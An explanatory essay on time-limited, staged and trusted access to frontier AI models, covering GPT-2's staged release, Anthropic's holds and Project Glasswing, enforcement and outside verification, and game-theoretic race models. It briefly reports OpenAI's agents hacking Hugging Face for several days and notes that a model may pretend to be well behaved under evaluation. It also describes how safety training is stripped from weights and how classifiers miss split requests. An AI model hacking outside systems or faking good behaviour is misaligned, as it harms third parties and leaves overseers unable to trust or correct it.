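# Time-limited and staged access to frontier AI systems, and whether deadlines hold under competition

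## Limits by time, stage and use, and what it means for one to hold

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers and governments sometimes limit who may use such a model, for how long, or for what. A developer may let outside testers examine the model first, give a few security firms access a few weeks early, or forbid particular uses. They usually set these limits because a capable model can also help people who mean harm, and because testers and defenders want time before everyone has it.

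A developer that waits loses ground to others building similar models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he argues that careful practice by one company can also pull its rivals upward. In a passage of the essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a two-month hold, meaning a period in which a developer does not take a step it could take, may use up much of a company's lead over the next. Whether developers keep their limits under that pressure is a question of fact, but answering it first requires some agreement on what the limits are and what counts as breaking one.

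### The steps at which access can stop

The first stage a developer can delay is pretraining, the long initial run in which a model learns from a mass of data. In late 2026, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Once a model exists, the developer's staff can use it before any outsider does, including to work on its successor. Reuters reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model. Outsiders can see almost nothing of either pretraining or internal use.

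Outside evaluators and government testers get access next, to look for dangerous capabilities before release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for their work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that no frontier company appears to have given evaluators more than that.

Vetted partners may then get the model under what developers call trusted access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes two arrangements. Under controlled access, the developer withholds the model from everyone else indefinitely. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the public gets it at a set time afterwards. The window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they install their protections before the public release and before sophisticated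 attackers obtain an equivalent model another way.

At general availability, any ordinary customer can use the model, but it still runs on servers that the developer controls. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, ends that control. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a host can monitor use, cap its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model, none of which a publisher of weights can do. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Many models' weights are never published, and a developer can skip other steps, but it can restrict access again after any step except publishing the weights.

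### Periods, stages, bans, and the dates attached to them

A limit can be a fixed period, a stage or a use ban. A fixed period ends after a stated time, as with Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for research on its successors during the first 14 days after training. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to one group, or in one version, before the next. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI first opened GPT-3 only to approved users. A use ban forbids particular uses of a model that is otherwise available. Shevlane's example is Google's image-analysis service, whose face recognition works only on a particular set of celebrities. A limit can be of more than one kind. Anthropic's promise sets a fixed period and bans one use during it.

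These limits involve two kinds of date that people often confuse. A not-before date is the earliest date on which a developer may take a step, such as starting a training run or opening a model to customers. A due date is the date by which someone must finish a piece of work, such as safety testing. A developer breaks a not-before date by acting early and a due date by finishing late. Postponing a release is therefore a form of caution, while postponing the completion of safety work is slippage. If testers receive a model late and the release date doesn't move, they lose days of testing even though nobody has broken the release date.

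An exit condition is a test that the developer must pass before a limit ends, whatever the date. Anthropic's pretraining delay has both a date and an exit condition, since the company said it would extend the delay if its safety and security progress fell short by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post of December 2026, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, that nobody outside will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready. The objection is fair up to a point, and it also applies to other limits. Anyone can check whether a developer kept to a dated limit on public release, but an outsider could hardly show that a developer had broken an undated limit on internal use when the developer itself judges the exit condition.

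### GPT-2, 2019

Commey calls the release of GPT-2 the canonical example of time as a policy instrument. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, it could write a page of coherent prose, though this often took several tries.

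In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code out of concern that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a much smaller model instead. OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It set no release date for the full model, but called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

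In May OpenAI published a larger version and described its approach as "staged release", the gradual release of a family of models over time. MIT Technology Review treated this as a revision of the company's February position. The sizes below are the ones OpenAI first gave, with its later figures in brackets.

| 2019 | Largest version open to the public | What OpenAI did with the rest |
|---|---|---|
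| 14 February | 117 million parameters (124 million) | Withheld the full model, with no date |
| May | 345 million (355 million) | Shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security |
| August | 762 million (774 million) | Planned to release the full model "in a few months", depending on findings |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | Published the full model's weights and code |

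Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives the date of the final stage. Each stage ended in a public download, so anyone could verify the sequence. The reasons given for each step, and most of what is known about what happened with partners, come from OpenAI itself.

Other groups mostly copied the restraint at first. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large version of its own, a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of its text generator Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter variant of its model. Between August and November, however, other developers released larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this in November but said it had kept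 to its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The small increase from the August version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on detection alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

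That last finding is hard to interpret because the staging may have worked, the misuse may have gone unseen, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI's remark that misuse would become more likely as outputs grew more reliable and coherent gives some support to the third explanation. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers at the time thought the staged release was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

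*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, instead of the developer. One reason was that auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

### The gradient of release and structured access

GPT-2's staged release gave the field a practice but little theory. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 to define six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and other components are also public. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study but gives the developer less control over its risks, while more closed release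 concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems. Solaiman found that after GPT-2's staged release, developers, especially large companies, closed or restricted language models more often.

Solaiman's definition of staged release includes a predetermined period in which the developer is supposed to research harms and watch for malicious use. No standard length exists, and she says only that substantial research generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. A stage can also fail without anyone deciding to end it. She reports that in 2022 Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

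Shevlane's idea of structured access starts from the observation that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy and alter a file of weights, but they can also use the model remotely, so the developer can give them access while keeping the file. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, either through the design of the model or through procedures such as vetting users. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls.

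Shevlane argues that, for a dual-use technology, no partial release of information gives users enough for the good purposes but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers, for example, once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for the code online could use the chatbot fully, and the rest could get nothing out of it. People who receive information can also pass it on, and whoever released it cannot take it back.

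The standing objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane answers that other bodies could make the access decisions, or governments could regulate those decisions. Toh and Jain would have regulators run the tiers themselves. The choice among these arrangements affects whether a limit holds under competitive pressure, because a developer that sets its own limit can also lift it.

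### What can become of a limit

Five outcomes cover nearly every case:

- Kept: the developer waited until the date, finished the work on time, or met the exit condition.
- Extended: the developer moved the date back before it arrived, or let the limit run on past it.
- Shortened: the limit ran for a while and the developer ended it early.
- Waived: the rule stayed in force on paper and the developer did not apply it.
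- Rewritten so that it no longer bound: the developer changed the rule itself, before or just as it would have applied.

OpenAI kept to its August 2019 plan for the full GPT-2. Its February decision to withhold the model is harder to classify. The decision had no end date that OpenAI could shorten, so "rewritten" fits best, although the company had announced the decision as an experiment and promised to review it. These categories don't cover a leak like Stable Diffusion's, because the developer did not choose it.

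Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a clearer case of rewriting. In its 2023 safety framework, the published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3, a deadline tied to an event. In May 2025 it released a model under Level 3 protections without the full definition it had promised. The company replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for Level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign evaluations, which were still missing.

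Nothing in that account involves a rival, which is the usual difficulty in attributing a break to competition. To show that competition was the cause, four things should be true: a rival made a relevant move shortly before; records from the time, such as emails, minutes or drafts, connect that move to the decision; the developer itself gave competition as a reason; and no other explanation, such as clean test results, a shortage of computing power or a government order, fits better. Timing alone proves little in a field where some company launches a model every few weeks. The developer's word alone is also weak evidence, because competition can be a convenient excuse. If only one or two of the four are true, competition may have contributed, but no stronger claim is justified.

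GPT-2 is an example. In May 2019 OpenAI listed likely replication and publication by others among its reasons for releasing the next version, so there is a statement from the developer made at the time. But the company also named several other factors and pointed to no particular rival's release. The evidence shows that competition influenced OpenAI's reasoning, but not that it was decisive. In November the pressure was more visible because larger models were already out, and OpenAI kept to its plan. This is only limited evidence that a plan can hold under competition, because OpenAI was giving the model away and probably lost little by waiting a few more weeks.

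Cases like these are also a biased sample. A developer that quietly drops an unannounced hold leaves no public record of it, while one that keeps a hold can publicise it afterwards, as Amodei did in October 2026 for the hold on Claude Mythos Preview. Companies presumably also prefer to announce limits they expect to keep. Both effects make holds look more reliable than they are. Published promises may be biased the other way, because broken promises are more likely to make the news than kept ones. A count of announced holds therefore cannot show how often developers keep their limits.

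Documents written under legal liability are somewhat more reliable. According to a Tech Trenches post, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October 2026 listed the pretraining delay among its risk factors, five weeks before Amodei's essay presented it as a safety measure. The post's author is scornful of the essay but accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic is still the only source for the dates.

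## How limits on access are written and enforced

A developer can comply with a vaguely worded limit without restraining itself much, because it decides afterwards what the words meant. A well-written limit leaves less to decide by specifying what triggers it, which step it blocks, when it ends, who may change it, which work it exempts and what the developer will publish.

### The parts of a limit

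Developers usually tie the trigger to a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels: High, for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for one that could open unprecedented new routes. A capability trigger doesn't restrict harmless models, but someone has to judge whether a model has the capability, and informed people disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from models that automate AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

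In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic collects test results, sees them rise a little with each model, and then decides by feel whether the total is too high. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear beforehand what result would cross the threshold. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release appears to cross it.

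A trigger based on the computing power used in training is cruder but avoids some of these arguments, because anyone with the figures can measure it, even in advance. However, Toh and Jain point out that the link between computing power and capability changes as algorithms improve, and they would use computing power only to set a minimum. Anthropic uses another simple trigger, the end of training, for its 14-day ban on research use, but it still has to say when training ended and which versions count as a new model. Triggers also miss capabilities that nobody can yet measure. In its 2025 text, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but puts long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a research category for which it was still developing tests.

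OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at its High level, and during development as well for a model at its Critical level. Restrictions on release or on customers don't limit use inside the company, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the hacking, which lasted several days.

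A developer can set a date for ending a limit, a condition for ending it, or both. A date lets defenders plan, but the limit then ends even if the safety work is unfinished. The usual problem with an exit condition is that it is vague, and without a date, a vague condition can keep the limit in place until customers and investors press the developer to interpret it generously. Setting both, as Anthropic did for its delayed pretraining run, guards against starting before the safety work is finished only if the company judges its own progress honestly.

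Someone must also have the power to change the limit. Toh and Jain consider the closely related question of who should decide how restricted a system is. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody independent verifies the result. Regulators have more authority, but statutory thresholds are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies systems against published tests. The same trade-off applies to waivers. Commercial pressure nearly always favours ending a hold early, so a sensible rule would let managers extend a hold on their own but require outside consent, or at least a published reason, to shorten it.

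Every hold needs exemptions, because nobody can test a model without running it. But exempt and forbidden work often look alike. Penetration testing, a simulated attack to find weak points, uses the methods of a real attack. Exemptions can also grow until the rule restricts very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing the improvement of AI models without halting training or technical progress. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had, so the limit would depend almost entirely on what counts as adequate.

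The last choice is how much to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says some details of its safety work would help malicious users and others, such as its computing and training methods, are commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for withholding details of the safeguards, but they apply only weakly to the trigger, the blocked step or the date, which reveal little. A developer that keeps those terms private can change them without anyone noticing.

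### Trusted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's trusted-access programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. In Anthropic's test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced them twice in several hundred attempts.

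About 50 organisations got access at first. They included Amazon's cloud division AWS, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). In June Anthropic began admitting about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). The new group added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors, along with vendors whose code many other organisations rely on. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

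Anthropic expected partners to use the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests. It put up $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its June announcement doesn't list the security requirements or describe how the company monitors what partners do, so outsiders can judge its choice of partners better than its supervision of them.

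Most claims about what the programme achieved also come from Anthropic. The company said that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Willison, a programmer who remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, checked an earlier claim by the company that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. He found a patch from March 2026 in OpenBSD's public records, and the surrounding code was about the right age. This supports the claim about the model's ability but does not show whether the restriction worked.

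Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A few months of exclusive access therefore protect people only to the extent that partners and maintainers can release fixes, which is the condition Commey set for a defender-first window. Extra weeks of searching may do more to lengthen the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed than to improve safety.

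OpenAI's trusted access for cyber work, which includes a programme called Daybreak, is based on the same idea. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. An individual researcher could in principle qualify under that description, whereas Glasswing admits organisations that Anthropic selects for the importance of their software. Anthropic plans a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations similar capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

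### One model in two versions

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block such models' most dangerous outputs. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. Later that month, it put a model of the same class on general sale.

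Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Fable 5 is available to any customer, while Claude Mythos 5 is for those who already had Mythos Preview, a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers certain Fable requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, as well as some attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. It kept the arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November, when thezvi described Mythos 5.2's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, as the only difference between the two.

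Ordinary customers get most of the model's capabilities, and Anthropic charges them twice the price of its Opus models. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get into the programme, but anyone with an account can use Fable 5, so the limit now depends on the classifiers that sort requests stopping every dangerous one. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had tested the safeguards internally and with outside attackers, and had set them "deliberately more conservative" at launch. That meant sending some legitimate scientific and security work to the weaker model.

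It is hard to say whether Anthropic met its own exit condition. It may have finished the safeguards within weeks of writing that nobody had them, or it may have decided that rerouting was good enough for a public version. "Highly robust" sets no measurable threshold, so both explanations fit the wording. Anthropic kept to its narrower statement about Mythos Preview, since Fable 5 is a different model.

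### Means of enforcement

A developer giving a partner access can start with a contract that limits the partner to permitted uses and requires it to meet security standards. Contracts work best against organisations with reputations and assets to lose. They do little to stop a dishonest employee or a thief with an employee's password, and a developer usually learns of a breach only after the harm is done.

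Identity checks connect each account to someone the developer can hold responsible. Toh and Jain would allow anonymous use of weak systems, but require registration for stronger ones, and identification and full records of use for frontier systems. The checks become harder to do well as a programme grows. Anthropic could examine 50 organisations closely, but it expects hundreds of thousands to need the most advanced cyber tools eventually, and nobody can vet that many as closely.

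Classifiers are programs, often smaller AI models, that examine requests or answers and decide whether to refuse, reroute or allow them. When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests are harmless. This makes rerouting appealing, because a wrongly flagged customer gets a weaker answer instead of none. A developer can reduce false alarms by loosening the classifier, but then more attacks get through. A classifier that considers one request at a time can also miss a harmful project split into requests that each look innocent.

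Logs help with that last problem because they let a developer look for patterns of use over days or across accounts. They also provide evidence for enforcing a contract. But logging can stop misuse only if someone reviews the records in time, and partners searching their own systems for flaws have good reason to object to a detailed record of what they find.

A developer that finds misuse can easily revoke access to a hosted model, because each request goes to a computer that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the developer can set that computer to refuse the user's account. A user who has downloaded the weights can run the model without contacting the developer, so the copy will still work even if the developer deletes the original file and bans the user. Users can also alter their copies, and a safety test of the original is weak evidence of how an altered copy will behave.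 Users can sometimes tamper with hosted models too. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, which let customers train it further on their own examples. In that case, the provider could detect the attack and cut off the account.

Governments can also order providers to cut off access. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic. Such an order would have little effect on copies of a model already on private machines. Revoking access to a hosted model prevents future use but does not remove exploits the model has already written.

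All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the weights secret. A thief who copies them gets the model without the contract, the identity check, the external classifiers or the logs, and can train away the refusals built into it. Even if the weights stay secret, a rival can build an equivalent model. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, even perfect enforcement by one developer would give defenders only that much time.

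### How an outsider could check a hold

To check a hold on training or internal use, an outsider needs someone inside the company, records that the company can't easily alter, or a statement that the company would have strong reasons not to falsify. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September 2026 to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

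Anthropic says a suitable evaluator must be financially and operationally independent, and expert enough to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be well behaved. The developer must give the evaluator access that extends to training and safeguards, and leave it free to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first team admitted on those terms. Three earlier reviews gave outsiders deep access for a shorter time or a narrower purpose. The sources for their terms are METR itself, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

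| Review in 2026 | Who, and for how long | What they could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring system | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit; 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose the redactions |
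| The Hugging Face attack | Two METR staff and one from Redwood; six days on OpenAI's premises | Evidence of how the agents had behaved | A report that notes any redaction important to its conclusions |
| The speed of AI research at Anthropic | METR; about 11 weeks, mid-August to late October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Its conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
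| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Six METR staff; announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a veto; Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories, and METR can dispute this publicly |

The right to disclose redactions matters a great deal to readers. After the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary and could not tell whether the company had cut anything important from it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. Reuters had reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic withholds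 its model architecture because of the same fear, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company tries to share the architecture when the question justifies it, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

METR's study of research speed was the first large test of such terms. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.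 He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the study was separate from the embedded scheme, which it predates.

Readers of that study have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and they can't form their own, since much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This is still a real gain, because METR was willing and able to publish its doubt about the early warning threshold, a finding that Anthropic had no commercial reason to welcome. But METR published on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the date its finding refers to. An evaluator that reports at that speed can establish that a developer ignored a trigger, but not in time to keep a 14-day hold in place.

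Independence is a harder problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and may not invite back one that offends them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it free use of their models. Anthropic's other early partner is Accenture, a commercial consultancy. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work, which is hard to reconcile with strict financial independence. Outside evaluators also have very different rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval before it publishes anything.

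Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, whereas METR's published rights are to observe and report. A developer that broke a hold might be embarrassed, but METR could not order it to stop. The embedded team also can't easily check how well Anthropic polices its customers, because it can't see customer data.

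Compute logs, which record which jobs ran on which chips and when, could provide evidence that depends less on anyone's impressions. A large pretraining run occupies many chips for weeks, so complete logs would probably show whether it began before its not-before date. Logs are less useful for enforcing a ban on a particular use, because a model helping to design its successor may leave much the same record as one serving customers. The developer could also omit a cluster or mislabel a job. An outside check would also need records from the cloud provider or the power supplier, and someone with permission to read them, although Anthropic regards computing as a commercially sensitive subject.

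Dated filings address a simpler kind of cheating, in which a company announces a hold after the fact or quietly changes its start date. A document filed with a regulator, such as Anthropic's share prospectus, records what the company had said by a certain date. False statements in a filing carry legal risk, but a company that honestly describes a plan and later changes its mind has not necessarily made one. A filing is therefore stronger evidence that a training run has not yet begun than that it will not begin before January.

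## Formal models of racing developers and of delayed release

Even a well-written limit that outsiders can check puts a developer at some disadvantage while its rivals keep working. Researchers have built mathematical models of how cautious a developer can be when rivals are close behind, and of what a delayed release achieves and for whom. These models cannot show what a real company did, but they are useful for identifying the facts on which the answers depend, such as the size of the leader's lead or how soon attackers can get a similar AI model elsewhere.

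### How much caution a lead can pay for

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

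Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The result most relevant to holds concerns teams that all know one another's capabilities. Developers are probably closer to this case now than they were in 2013, since published test scores show roughly how strong each released model is. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the leader's safety level is

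s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues support this with one sentence of reasoning, which can be filled in as follows. If the leader chooses s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap. Its best winning choice is just under that level, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The second team therefore lowers its safety to win only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e.

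With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the second team would have to lower its safety level to 0.2, and winning at that level is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to lower its safety level. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution.

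The leading developer's room for caution depends on the size of its lead and on enmity, which is how bad developers consider losing to a rival compared with a disaster. If they consider losing as bad as a disaster, the leader can give up its whole lead for caution, but no more. As a loose analogy, a developer two months ahead could then delay release for two months. It could delay for longer than its lead if its rivals would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly.

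Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leader that can see a rival just behind has more reason to cut corners than a team that can't tell where it stands, because the leader knows that doing so would decide the race, while the other team sees only a modest chance that it would. But in some cases, such as when skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

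This result concerns knowledge about capability, so it is not an argument against all outside inspection of developers. An evaluator who reported only whether a hold was still in force would tell rivals little about a developer's capability. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. They also suggest that teams could use agreements to escape the equilibrium, though they do not model such agreements.

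The formula assumes a single winner. Frontier developers sell competing AI systems, so coming second is often still profitable. In the model's terms, this means lower enmity and more room for caution. But Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team knows the risk of disaster and fully accounts for it. A developer that underestimates the risk, or expects others to bear most of the harm, will take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

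### Races in which players copy the winners

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a family of race models by The Anh Han and colleagues. In these models, which use evolutionary game theory, players imitate whichever strategy earns more instead of working out the best one. Pairs of players race through many rounds towards a large prize. Some always play SAFE and others always play UNSAFE. An UNSAFE player develops faster, but it may lose its earnings in a disaster and may also be found out during the race.

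*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs for a single round. The two players share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, SAFE players pay a cost c for their precautions, and UNSAFE players move s times as fast (s now stands for speed). With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| Player's choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
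|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

UNSAFE pays more in each round whatever the rival does. Only the risk of disaster, or of discovery, counts against it.

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes three possible outcomes, depending on the speed advantage and the risk of disaster. UNSAFE play spreads if the risk is low enough and SAFE play spreads if it is high enough, and in both cases the players are better off for it. In between, UNSAFE play spreads even though the players would be better off if everyone played SAFE.

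A simplified calculation that counts only the final prize shows how wide this middle zone can be. Two UNSAFE players finish s times as fast as two SAFE players and keep the prize with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of disaster. The group therefore does better with SAFE when s(1 − p) is less than 1. But an UNSAFE player who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize instead of half. In a population split evenly between the two types, this triples the advantage of UNSAFE play, so SAFE spreads only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1. If cutting corners makes a player 1.5 times as fast, SAFE is better for the group when the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%, but it spreads only when the risk exceeds about 78%.

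*Evolutionary game theory* treats only the middle zone as needing regulation. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all UNSAFE play reduces it in the middle zone but also suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low. Punishing only players who have voluntarily committed to safety reduces UNSAFE play in the middle zone without suppressing that innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) is named after this result.

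The result partly supports voluntary promises, but only if someone detects and punishes breaches. METR has no power to punish Anthropic. It is also doubtful how far a model of imitation in a large population applies to a handful of developers that can each plan their responses to one another.

### Why a pause with a known last day may unravel

In these race models, any round may be the last, and the players know only the average number of rounds to expect. A hold with a published end date is different because everyone knows its last day.

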